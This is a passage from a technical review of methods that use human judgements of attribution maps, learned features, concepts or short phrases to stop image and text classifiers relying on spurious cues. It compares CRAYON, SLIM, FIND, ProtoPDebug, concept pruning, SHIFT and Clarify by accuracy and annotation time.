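On both tasks, yes-or-no answers about maps worked better than masks or boxes, which contain more information and take longer to make. The other methods also had better annotations, because they used regions supplied with the bird dataset or generated by software for the faces, while CRAYON used real workers' answers. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not separately test, that masks do worse because they contain only zeros and ones, which a smooth attribution map can never match exactly. CRAYON instead compares one smooth map with another.

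The advantage of yes-or-no answers over boxes is less certain than the table suggests. For the smile task, the researchers' boxes enclosed the eyes and mouth, so they also covered the nose and cheeks, where hair often falls. In Lee and colleagues' earlier draft, the boxes covered only the mouth, and worst-group accuracy was 74.3% with boxes and 74.4% with yes-or-no answers. The draft also used other starting models and settings, so the placement of the boxes may not explain the whole difference between 74.3% and the 33.3% in the table.

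On birds, the draft had the opposite order, with 51.3% for boxes and 47.9% for yes-or-no answers about maps. In that test, software generated the yes-or-no answers by checking how much each map overlapped the bird, and the penalty weights also differed. In the later paper, boxes had slightly higher average accuracy across the four bird groups, at 85.9% compared with 85.2%. So the evidence that a yes-or-no answer can replace a mask is good, but the evidence that it produces a better repair depends on the settings.

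#### How many maps people need to judge

The bird result of 72.3% used judgements on all 4,795 training pictures. Lee and colleagues also tried random samples, and 500 maps were enough for a worst-group accuracy of 69.7% and a mean across groups of 83.6%. The paper's text gives these two figures in the opposite order, but the worst group's accuracy can't be higher than the mean. Their code repository labels 72.3% as the worst-group accuracy and 85.2% as the mean when people judge every map, which also fits this reading.

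Nine tenths of the judgements therefore added less than three points. The earlier draft reports a similar result on faces, where judging 1,000 of 20,200 maps gave 80.6% and judging all of them gave 82.3%. People had to judge 10% of the dataset for birds and 5% for faces. For a new dataset, a count of a few hundred to a thousand maps may be a better guide than either percentage, although this is based on only two datasets.

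A random sample of 500 bird pictures contains only about six of the 56 waterbirds on land, so the repair can't depend much on judgements of that group. It presumably works because the model learns from the other pictures to look at birds in general.

One set of judgements can also help repair more than one model. Lee and colleagues used the maps and judgements from their original network to repair five networks with a different architecture, ConvNeXt. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.2% to 76.7% on birds and from 26.8% to 49.5% on smiles, with no new human work. The smile result is far below the 83.3% the original network reached, so maps from one network are probably less useful for repairing another.

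### Judging units instead of maps

In the pruning version of CRAYON, people answer the same kind of question about the network's units. For each of a unit's three image patches, a worker says whether the highlight is on the bird. The developers remove every unit for which most patches get a no, then retrain only the network's final layer.

The 2,048 units would need 6,144 patches, but many units shared patches, so the bird classifier needed only 2,060 different ones. One worker judged each patch. The researchers removed 1,034 units, about half, and worst-group accuracy rose to 69.0%. For the smile classifier, they removed 1,871 units, or 91%.

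Pruning had little effect until people had judged most of the units. One likely reason is that many units respond to the background, so the final layer can still detect the water if developers remove only some of them. A developer with a small budget would do better with maps. Having two workers judge each of 500 maps took 1,000 answers, less than half the 2,060 for pruning, and gave a slightly better result.

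Pruning also did little on a task with nine classes of objects, such as dogs, fish and vehicles. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds at random, accuracy was 78.3% before pruning and 78.6% after. Removing a unit affects every class, including those for which it is relevant. Judging maps for only a tenth of the training pictures raised accuracy to 80.9%.

Developers who want both repairs have to prune first, because the patches describe the units of the original network, and the attention penalties may change what those units respond to.

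### One judgement for each cluster

In a random sample, many maps show the same mistake. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *SLIM*, reduced the number of judgements further by having people look at one representative map for each cluster of similar pictures. SLIM also uses the answers differently. CRAYON corrects the existing model's attention, but SLIM selects a small, balanced set of pictures and trains on that. It works in seven steps:

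1. The developers train a model in the ordinary way and compute an attribution map for each picture.
2. Software takes the picture's features from inside the network and weights them by the map, so that the features the model attends to count most. It then places all the pictures on a plane, with similar ones close together. Xuan and colleagues call this the attention space.
3. A clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the plane into $n$ clusters, and the software picks the picture closest to the centre of each.
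4. A person looks at the maps of these $n$ pictures and says whether the highlight is in the right place.
5. The software spreads the answers to neighbouring pictures, which gives every picture a probability that the model looked at the right thing. It discards the pictures with a low probability.
6. It clusters the remaining pictures twice, once by what the model attended to and once by everything else. For birds, this should separate kinds of bird and kinds of background.
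7. It draws a balanced sample from the combinations, and the developers train a new model on it.

The sampling in step 7 gives more places to clusters with more varied pictures. If $\bar d_i$ is the average distance of the pictures in cluster $i$ from its centre, and $N$ is the total number of pictures to draw, the cluster gets

$$n_i = N\,\frac{\bar d_i}{\sum_j \bar d_j}$$

pictures. The software then divides each cluster's places among the backgrounds in the same way. With 480 places and two bird clusters whose average distances are 2 and 3, for example, one gets 192 places and the other 288. The size of a cluster does not enter the formula, so a common combination such as landbirds on land can't crowd out the rare ones.

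The judgements in step 4 are only useful if neighbours on the plane have similar maps. Xuan and colleagues compared the maps within each cluster and found that they were more alike in the attention space than in a space built from the features alone. For the bird pictures, the similarity stopped improving at about 120 clusters, so the researchers chose 120 judgements. A developer can find this point before anyone looks at the maps.

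#### Why balanced data should help

To support their choice of pictures, Xuan and colleagues use an earlier mathematical result about a small two-layer network. Let $a$ be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature gives the right answer, $s$ the strength of the spurious feature, and $c$ the strength of the real evidence. Early in training, the network learns the spurious feature quickly and hardly learns the real evidence if

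$$c^3 < (2a - 1)\,s^3$$

In Waterbirds, $a$ is 0.95, so the network would neglect the bird if its signal were less than about 97% as strong as the background's. If $a$ fell to 0.6, that threshold would drop to 58%. At 0.5, the background gives no information, and the condition for neglect cannot hold.

This also suggests a reason to keep the pictures whose maps are right. If the model looked at the bird even though 95% of the data favoured the background, the bird in that picture is probably a strong signal, and a model trained on balanced data should learn from it easily. The result describes an idealised network, and Xuan and colleagues treat it as inspiration for the method, not a guarantee.

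#### The annotation curve

The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, for different numbers of judgements. The skin task is the one with coloured plasters.

| Judgements | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 78.2 | 85.9 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 89.3 |
| Skin lesions | 75.3 | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 79.8 |

Ordinary training gave 62.6% on birds and 56.7% on skin lesions. On birds, going from 60 to 120 judgements added 11 points, and the next 60 added almost nothing. On the CelebA hair-colour task, ordinary training gave 47.7%, 100 judgements gave 86.4%, and 200 gave 89.4%.

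Xuan and colleagues also used SLIM to select pictures from the validation set instead of the training set, then retrained only the final layer on those pictures. With 40 judgements, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.0%. But the Waterbirds validation set was already largely balanced, with each kind of bird on water about as often as on land. The CelebA result is more informative because blond men are as rare in its validation set as in its training set. SLIM reached 89.4% there with 70 judgements.

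Worst-group accuracy also depends on how much of the training set SLIM selects. On the bird dataset, it was 89.1% when SLIM selected 10% of the training set and 82.3% when SLIM selected 12%. This drop is twice the loss from cutting the judgements from 120 to 90. To find the best size by trial, a developer would have to measure worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels.

#### What the judgements add

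Xuan and colleagues compared SLIM with methods that use other kinds of annotation. The table shows the best worst-group accuracy, in percent, for each kind.

| Annotation used in training | Birds | Blond hair | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 62.6 | 47.7 | 56.7 |
| None, best automatic repair | 88.5 | 88.8 | 72.3 |
| Yes or no, SLIM on the training set | 89.1 | 89.4 | 79.1 |
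| Group labels for the validation set | 89.6 | 89.8 | 71.9 |
| Group labels for the training set | 89.9 | 88.9 | 66.8 |

SLIM was clearly ahead on skin lesions and came within a point of the best method on birds and blond hair. On those last two tasks, however, it was only 0.6 points better than CnC, a repair that uses no human judgements. CnC compares pictures that share a class but that the first model treated differently, and it processes 2 to 12 times as much data as SLIM's starting model did. A few minutes of human time therefore mainly saved machine time on these two tasks. The judgements clearly improved the model only on skin lesions, where they came from domain experts, whose time costs more than a crowd worker's.

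SLIM also needed few judgements on other tasks. In NICO, a set of animal photographs, each animal appeared mostly in one setting, such as sheep on grass. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 11.9%, while SLIM reached 78.0% with 40 judgements.

### Seconds per judgement and agreement between workers

Xuan and colleagues measured how long these judgements take. They chose 120 random pictures from each of two datasets and recruited 60 workers for each of two tasks. One task was to say whether the highlight was in the right place, and the other was to choose the best description of the background, which amounts to giving a group label. They excluded unusually short and long times. Agreement is the share of workers who gave the most common answer to a picture.

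| | Seconds | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, yes or no | 4.5 | 94.6% |
| Birds, background | 4.9 | 81.9% |
| NICO, yes or no | 5.3 | 95.1% |
| NICO, background | 7.9 | 70.1% |

On birds, judging a map took only 0.4 seconds less than labelling the background, so almost all of SLIM's saving comes from asking fewer questions. The difference on NICO is larger, and Xuan and colleagues think this may be because the workers had more backgrounds to choose from. The number of options probably affects agreement too. With two options, the most common answer always gets at least half of the votes, but with eight it can get far fewer.

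Workers who follow the same instructions may agree closely, but other people may apply a different standard. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, one annotator accepted 69% of the maps for the validation pictures. Three students, by majority vote, accepted only 45% of the maps for the test pictures, even though nearly the same model produced both sets of maps. The students saw each map next to maps from three repaired models, which may have made them stricter.

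At 4.5 seconds each, 120 judgements take 9 minutes. Judging each of the 4,795 training pictures once would take 6 hours, and labelling all their backgrounds would take about 6.5 hours. The next table assumes the same 4.5 seconds per judgement for each repair of the bird classifier, though Lee and colleagues' workers saw three versions of each picture and may have been slower.

| | Judgements | Time | Worst group before | Worst group after |
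|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAYON, all maps, two workers | 9,590 | 12 h | 28.4% | 72.3% |
| CRAYON, 500 maps, two workers | 1,000 | 75 min | 28.4% | 69.7% |
| CRAYON, pruning | 2,060 | 2 h 35 min | 28.4% | 69.0% |
| SLIM, 120 maps | 120 | 9 min | 62.6% | 89.1% |
| SLIM, 60 maps | 60 | 4.5 min | 62.6% | 78.2% |

These times assume one answer per map for SLIM. A single answer is riskier in SLIM than in CRAYON because it applies to about 40 pictures, and a wrong one could spread to all of them unless correct answers from nearby clusters outweigh it. Using three workers per map would still take only 27 minutes.

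The times also leave out reading the instructions, which can add up when many people each answer only a few questions. Across its three datasets, the CRAYON study needed roughly 69,000 answers, or about 12 per worker. At 4.5 seconds each, they would take 86 hours. If each of the 5,893 workers spent one minute on the instructions, that would add 98 hours. The total would be much lower if fewer workers each judged a hundred maps.

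### Why the two methods' scores can't be ranked

In the table, SLIM has a higher final accuracy than CRAYON and takes much less human time, but the accuracies are hard to compare because the two studies started from different models. Ordinary training gave 28.4% in the CRAYON study and 62.6% in the SLIM study, on the same dataset and with the same type of network. CRAYON raised accuracy by 44 points and SLIM by 26.5, but CRAYON's model also had more room to improve because it started lower.

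The setting strongly affects the scores of other methods that appear in both papers. Lee and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy on birds of 47.0% for CnC, while Xuan and colleagues report 88.5%. For JTT, which gives extra weight to training pictures that a first model got wrong, they report 46.9% and 83.1%. Both methods learn from the first model's mistakes, so their results probably depend heavily on how that model was trained. Because scores for the same method differ by about 40 points between the papers, the 17-point gap between CRAYON and SLIM is little evidence about which is better. Neither group tested the other's method on its own starting model.

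Xuan and colleagues' comparison of annotation effort also overstates how much CRAYON needs. It lists CRAYON as needing judgements on 100% of the training set, and SLIM on 2.5%. Its source for CRAYON is a 2023 workshop paper, *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Image Classifiers with Simple Yes-no Feedback*, so it omits the later result with 500 maps. By that result, CRAYON needs about four times as many maps as SLIM, not 40 times, although using two workers per map doubles the number of answers. The comparison also lists boxes at 100%, but *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* found that boxes on 1% of pictures helped.

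### Features inside the highlighted region

Neither a yes-or-no judgement about a region nor a mask can separate two cues in the same place. Xuan and colleagues name colour and lighting as features that SLIM overlooks. If a model recognises zeros by their red colour, its map highlights the digit, and a careful worker will say yes. SLIM would then keep the picture as a good example. CRAYON would train the model to keep basing its prediction on the digit's region, which doesn't stop it from using the colour.

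A person who draws a mask may notice that a ruler overlaps the lesion and tell the developers, but a worker who can only answer yes or no can't report it. Adding a "can't tell" button would take little effort, and the developers could send only the pictures marked that way to an expert.

SLIM can still help when a feature is spread over a picture. Gender is such a feature, and SLIM raised worst-group accuracy on the blond-hair task by more than 40 points. A worker can reject a map that highlights the eyes or chin when the task is to judge hair colour. Step 6 may also help, because it groups pictures by what lies outside the highlight, including most of the face in these photographs.

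## Judging a feature once instead of judging every example

Once a person rejects a feature, such as a word or a unit that responds to water, developers can remove its influence from every prediction, including predictions for inputs not yet collected. Rejecting an attribution map is a judgment about one picture, or at most a cluster of similar pictures. The effort of judging features therefore depends on the number of features, which does not grow with the dataset.

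Judging a feature usually takes longer than judging an example, because the person has to look at several inputs to see what the feature responds to. But if a model has 30 features and each takes ten times as long to judge as an example, judging the features is quicker for any dataset with more than 300 examples. The pruning version of CRAYON relies on this time saving, and other methods differ from it mainly in what they show the person.

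### Words and their weights

The simplest feature is a word. Many early studies of text debugging used a Naive Bayes classifier, which scores class $c$ for a text $x$ as

$$\text{score}_c(x) = \log P(c) + \sum_w n_w(x)\,\log P(w \mid c)$$

Here $n_w(x)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the text, $P(c)$ is how common the class is, and $P(w \mid c)$ is how common the word is within the class. If the classifier treats somebody's name as a sign of atheism, changing that word's weight corrects the score of every message containing the name, whereas a person who can only label messages has to find and label enough messages from the other class that contain the name to offset its weight.

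Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested this kind of feedback in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*. Their system explained each prediction, and users could add words, remove words or adjust the weights. Participants corrected the system's mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people who spent the same time with a traditional learning system, and their understanding of the system was 52% higher.

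Before people can judge a neural network's features, developers need a way to show them what those features respond to, because the network computes the features itself and people can't read them as they would words.

### Word clouds for learned text features

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, used word clouds. Their classifiers had 30 features, each of which responded to certain phrases of two, three or four words. The cloud for a feature contained the phrases that activated it in the training texts, with stronger ones in larger type. Ten Mechanical Turk workers looked at each cloud and said which class it suited, or that it could be either. If the majority did not choose the class that the model used the feature for, the researchers disabled the feature. The model's output then became

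$$p = \text{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,f + b\big)$$

where $f$ contains the 30 feature values, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the final layer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. $Q$ is a table of ones with a row for each class and a column for each feature, and $\odot$ multiplies $W$ and $Q$ entry by entry. Disabling a feature sets its column in $Q$ to zero. The researchers then retrained the final layer on the original data.

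Each model needed 300 answers, whether it had learned from 863 newsgroup posts or from 10,144 texts labelled for abusive language.

To test whether people can judge features this way, the researchers ranked a restaurant-review classifier's features by the workers' answers and disabled a third of them at a time. F1 was 0.732 with all the features, fell to 0.676 without the top third, and rose slightly to 0.743 without the bottom third.

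The method helped most when the training data had obvious artefacts. In the newsgroup posts, people's names were strong cues for atheism. Based on workers' answers, the researchers disabled about 14 of the 30 features. F1 on similar posts fell from 0.853 to 0.828, but on web pages about religion it rose from 0.731 to 0.799. The clothing reviews had no such artefacts, and disabling six features of a classifier trained on them raised its F1 on music reviews only from 0.695 to 0.701.

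#### What the reviewers counted as irrelevant

The other two tasks were to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses' and to detect abusive language, with gender as the spurious feature in both. The researchers measured gender bias by adding up how far the error rate for texts about men and the error rate for texts about women each differed from the overall rate. After the crowd workers finished, one annotator applied a stricter rule and disabled every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word.

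| | Original | Crowd workers | One strict annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surgeon or nurse** | | | |
| Features disabled | 0 | 11.3 | 12 |
| False-positive gap | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| False-negative gap | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| **Abusive language** | | | |
| Features disabled | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| False-positive gap | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| False-negative gap | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
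| F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

On the abusive-language task, the workers' answers made the bias worse. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept those features. The strict annotator did better with 30 answers than the workers did with 300, so a clear rule helped more than extra opinions. But the rule only works once somebody has identified gender as the problem.

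In their later survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni say that FIND handles significant faults better than subtle ones, and they use gender bias in abusive-language detection as an example of a significant fault. The table supports this example only for the strict annotator. The surgeon-or-nurse task would have been a better example.

The number of features also limits the method. BERT, a widely used language model, has 768 features before its final layer, so it would require 7,680 answers if ten workers judged each word cloud. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest judging larger components of such a model, called attention heads, instead.

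### Image prototypes

Some image classifiers use features that people can inspect. For each class, a part-prototype network stores a few prototypes, which are small patches from the training pictures, such as a wing or a beak. It compares these prototypes with every part of a new picture and adds up the matches to get a score for each class. If the network has learned to associate a seabird with water, one of that bird's prototypes may be a patch of sea.

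Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, developed a debugger for these models called ProtoPDebug. It works as follows:

1. The software shows a person each prototype on the training pictures that match it best, with an attribution map for each.
2. If a map highlights something irrelevant, the person marks it. The software cuts out the highlighted patch and adds it to a list of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all of them.
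3. The person can also mark good patches that the model should remember.
4. The developers train the model further, with penalties based on both lists.
5. The person reviews the new prototypes, and the loop ends when they find nothing irrelevant.

The penalty for forbidden patches is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{v} \sum_{y=1}^{v}\; \max_{p \in P_y,\; f \in F_y} \text{act}(p, f)$$

where $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ contains the prototypes of class $y$, and $F_y$ contains its forbidden patches. The activation $\text{act}(p, f)$ is high when the network represents the two patches similarly. For each class, the penalty therefore depends on the prototype that most resembles a forbidden patch. Because the list stays in place during later training, the model is less likely to learn the same patch again. Simply deleting the prototype would not have this effect.

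#### Three patches against 200 masks

To compare this with masks, Bontempelli and colleagues used photographs of five bird species, with about 40 training images per species. They added a square at a random position in the pictures of three species, using a different colour for each species. ProtoPDebug received three forbidden patches, one per colour. A competing method penalised prototypes that matched masked pixels.

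With three patches, ProtoPDebug performed as well on pictures without squares as a model trained without them. Three masks did not improve performance, and even masks on all of the roughly 200 training pictures did not fully solve the problem. One patch can apply to every picture because the square looks the same wherever it is. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the mask method, because the researchers used the penalty strength from that method's original paper and got inconsistent results with other values.

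The researchers had placed the squares themselves, so nobody had to find them. ProtoPDebug occasionally learned to use the water in the pictures, which was not on its list.

#### Repeated rounds on natural backgrounds

The researchers then tested the full loop on five species whose classification depended heavily on the background, using a model with two prototypes per species. In the first round, several prototypes showed branches or sky. After the first correction, one species' prototype moved from the branches to a chain that also appeared in its pictures, and removing it took a second correction. All ten prototypes were acceptable in the third round.

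With five pictures per prototype, three rounds come to 150 attribution maps. Average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of prototype activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88. A person who judged the features only once would have missed the chain, because the model started using it only after the repair.

A harder test was detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, with training and test images from different collections. After several rounds of feedback, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, but the classifier was still poor. Here the person also had to mark good patches, because artefacts were so common that it was hard for the model to learn to use anything else.

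A later version of the paper adds an online experiment with laypeople. It concludes that the feedback is simple to give and effective for learning prototypes free of spurious features.

### Pruning named concepts

Prototypes and word clouds leave the person to work out what a feature means. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave each feature a name instead. They started with a trained network and a bank of concept directions, such as "dog" or "stripes". For a picture $x$, the score for concept $i$ is

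$$s_i(x) = \frac{\langle f(x), c_i\rangle}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2}$$

where $f(x)$ contains the network's activations and $c_i$ is the concept direction. A simple linear model then predicts the class from these scores. If it gives "dog" a large weight for the class "table", a person can set that weight to zero, and the model stops counting the dog score as evidence for a table in any picture.

#### The 34-second repair

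In the user study, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers each edited models for nine tasks. One class in each task had a spurious feature. For example, every training picture of a keyboard also showed a cat, while the test pictures had no cats. Users saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class and selected the ones to remove. They were not told what the spurious feature was or how accurate the model was.

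On average, users removed 3.65 concepts in 34.3 seconds. The table shows accuracy on the affected class. The researchers also tested a version of the model with a second predictor that can use all of the network's activations.

| | Concepts only | With second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random concepts removed | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Users' choices removed | 71.9% | 73.6% |
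| Best choices, found with test data | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Retrained on test-like data | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Each of the 30 users improved the models on average, and 26 improved them in at least six of the nine tasks. Removing the same number of concepts at random slightly lowered accuracy, so the gain came from the users' choices. The users achieved about 80% of the gain possible with the best choices from the same ten concepts. Retraining gained about twice as much as the users did, but it requires pictures without the spurious feature.

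A user spent about five minutes in total on nine models. The study is unusually useful for estimating human effort because it timed both the search and the annotation. But the software had already narrowed the search to the affected class and ten concepts, and the users were familiar with machine learning.

#### The cost of the concept bank

Fitting each concept's direction took 50 pairs of pictures, so a bank of 170 concepts would need 17,000 labelled pictures. The researchers took these from existing datasets. They also tested CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text that can turn a concept's written name into a direction without labelled examples. The user study used concepts made this way.

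CLIP was less reliable for specialist concepts, such as the bluish-white veil that dermatologists look for in skin lesions. The eight concepts in the skin lesion bank came instead from an annotated medical dataset. If a bank contains only medical signs, a person reviewing it can't remove a spurious feature such as a ruler, because it isn't on the list.

Predicting from concepts alone can also make the model less accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with concepts from labelled pictures and to 60.0% with CLIP concepts. The second predictor recovered most of this loss, but it can bring the spurious feature back. In a separate test, the researchers removed the known spurious concept and rescaled the remaining weights, and accuracy rose 9.3 points without the second predictor and 5.8 points with it.

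### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Language models have many units whose top examples seem to have nothing in common, so a person can't say whether the unit is relevant. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For activations $x$, it computes

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

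Each $v_i$ is a direction that represents one feature, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training makes this error small, while a penalty on the values of $f_i$ keeps most of them at or near zero. This sparsity is meant to give each feature a single meaning.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features to repair a classifier, with a method they call SHIFT. Their autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and there were several autoencoders for each layer, so a person couldn't review every feature. The researchers therefore estimated how much the classifier's loss $m$ would change if a feature were set to zero:

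$$\text{effect}_i(x) = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x)$$

Computing each feature's effect exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature, so they approximated it from gradients. They then reviewed only the features with a large effect.

#### Sixty-seven judgements

The classifier used Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so no one could tell from the labels whether the developers intended the classifier to use profession or gender.

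The selection left 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most without it. They judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language, and removed them. The table shows accuracy on a balanced set of biographies. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

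| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 ordinary units chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing the same number with gender labels, and the worst group did 13 points better under human judgement. The further training on the original data, in which gender still predicted the profession perfectly, did not restore the reliance on gender because the relevant features were no longer available.

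At two minutes per judgement, the review would take about two and a quarter hours. This excludes training the autoencoders, which takes a lot of computing but is needed only once per model. The result comes from one task, and the reviewers knew that gender was the spurious feature because they had built the dataset. Someone who didn't know might still reject a feature for female-associated language, because such language isn't obviously relevant to telling nurses from professors.

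#### Later work without human reviewers

Several later studies use the same biographies but replace the person's judgement. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) selects features that are informative about the known spurious feature, then has a language model filter out those it can't interpret. Scores before and after filtering correlated at 0.81. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses labels to choose between 1 and 200 features to remove, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version of SHIFT to compare combinations of autoencoders. These studies help developers choose an autoencoder, but they don't show how well people judge its features.

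In June 2026, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* introduced CircuitLasso, a faster way to select the features. It matched SHIFT's accuracy, and sometimes slightly exceeded it, with fewer features and much less computing time. A shorter list would also save human time if a person reviews it.

#### Muting units with 50 labels

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) eliminated the review of features in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. People label a small number of pictures by whether each contains the spurious feature. The software measures how strongly each autoencoder unit's activation correlates with these labels and mutes the 1% of units with the highest correlations. The original classifier stays unchanged.

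The table compares this with retraining the classifier's final layer on pictures with group labels. It shows worst-group accuracy in percent for two image networks, ResNet50 and the older AlexNet. Muting with 50 labels used 25 pictures with the feature and 25 without, all from one class. The other two repairs used 25 pictures from each of the four groups.

| | Before | Muting, 50 labels | Muting, 100 labels | Retraining final layer, 100 labels |
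|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 20.6 |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 |
| Birds, ResNet50 | 67.9 | 81.8 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| Birds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 45.6 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

Muting did better in three of the four cases, but not for AlexNet on birds. With 800 labels, retraining the final layer also overtook muting for AlexNet on skin lesions, 66.1% to 58.9%.

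Labelling pictures from only one class can save more than half the time. Half of the benign lesions had coloured plasters, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones did. To find 25 malignant pictures with plasters, somebody would have to look through about 5,000 malignant pictures on average, whereas a little over 50 benign pictures would usually be enough to find 25 with plasters. Xuan and colleagues' workers needed five seconds to label a bird's background, and at that speed 50 labels take about four minutes.

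Unlike SHIFT, this approach needs somebody to name the spurious feature first, but nobody has to interpret a unit. Although Ahsan and colleagues had 800 labelled validation pictures, they report that accuracy stayed roughly level until they muted more than 70% of the units, so developers may not need extra labels to choose what percentage to mute.

### When one judgement per feature is not enough

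A single feature can have several meanings. The FIND classifiers had features that responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which contains both a gendered word and a legitimate sign of the profession. A person judging such a feature can only keep both signals or remove both. On the abusive-language task, the strict annotator removed such mixed features, which reduced the bias but lowered F1 by four points.

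A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate such meanings, but it leaves part of the activations unexplained. In Marks and colleagues' model, this part, called the error term, contained 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. A spurious feature in the error term would not appear on the reviewer's list.

Conversely, many features can carry the same meaning, so the reviewer has to find nearly all of them. In SHIFT, the researchers removed 55 features to deal with one spurious cue. If the reviewer has an independent 90% chance of recognising each relevant feature, the chance of finding all of them is 35% for ten features and 0.3% for 55. Missing a few weak features may not matter much, but missing one strong feature could be enough for the model to keep relying on the cue.

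Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues saw similar redundancy in another type of text classifier, which reads a text word by word in both directions. On restaurant reviews, disabling two-thirds of its features lowered F1 by less than five points. The workers' rankings were also less useful for this classifier, since removing the features they ranked in the middle third hurt it more than removing those in the top third. The researchers suspect their word clouds did not accurately show what these features did.

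Whether a feature is spurious can depend on the class. Flowers, for example, are part of a daisy but spurious for a butterfly. ProtoPDebug can forbid a patch for one class only, and concept pruning changes the weight between one concept and one class. FIND removes a feature for every class at once, although its table $Q$ has a separate entry for each class and could allow a feature to be removed for only some of them.

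Separate judgements for each class add up quickly, as they did for Singla and Feizi. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) found that accuracy nearly stopped improving at 300 concepts, and that the number needed did not depend on the number of classes. But 300 concepts and 1,000 classes make 300,000 pairs. Reviewing only the ten most important concepts for each class would take a person about nine and a half hours at Yuksekgonul and colleagues' 34.3 seconds per class. That is close to the 13 hours that Neuhaus and colleagues' reviewer spent on principal components. However, Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider it an open question whether concepts chosen by people are enough to solve a task as large as ImageNet.

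## Describing the failure in words, by people or by AI models

A person who notices that a bird classifier fails on pictures with trees in the background can describe the failure in a short phrase, such as "forest background". The phrase applies to the whole dataset, as a judgment about a neural feature does, but the person doesn't have to work out what any part of the network responds to. However, the developers need software that can identify which pictures the phrase describes.

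*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces an interface for this kind of feedback. The interface uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, to match phrases with pictures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the same model to name concepts.

### From a phrase to a repaired model

Clarify works as follows:

1. The developers train a classifier in the ordinary way and run it on a validation set with class labels.
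2. The interface shows a user pictures from one class, with the correct predictions on the left and the wrong ones on the right.
3. The user looks for a difference between the two sides and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ...".
4. CLIP measures how similar each validation picture is to the phrase. The interface splits the pictures at a similarity threshold and shows how well the phrase separates the errors.
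5. The user revises the phrase, either because it describes the wrong thing or because CLIP responds better to other words.
6. The software splits the training pictures of that class by the same threshold and retrains the classifier's last layer.

In step 2, the user sees pictures and predictions but no attribution maps, and has to infer the spurious feature from the errors. Looking at errors makes a rare group easier to find. Suppose a classifier gets 40% of waterbirds on land wrong and 2% of waterbirds on water. If 5% of waterbirds are on land, as in the Waterbirds training set, they make up about half of the misclassified waterbirds. If the validation set had no waterbirds on land, the user would have no such errors to look at, but an attribution map could still highlight the water.

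The phrase also tends to name the opposite of the spurious feature. A model that relies on water to recognize waterbirds fails on waterbirds in a forest, so the user writes "forest".

For a phrase $T$, the score in step 4 is

$$E = 2\,\big(\max_\tau \text{Acc}_\tau(T) - 0.5\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the similarity threshold. $\text{Acc}_\tau$ is the average of two shares, the share of errors above the threshold and the share of correct predictions below it. If 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct predictions are above the best threshold, $\text{Acc}_\tau$ is 0.85 and the score is 0.7. A useless phrase scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

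For the repair, let $D_>$ be the training pictures of the class that are more similar to the phrase than the threshold, and $D_\le$ the rest. The software minimises the larger of the two average losses:

$$\max\big(L(D_>),\, L(D_\le)\big)$$

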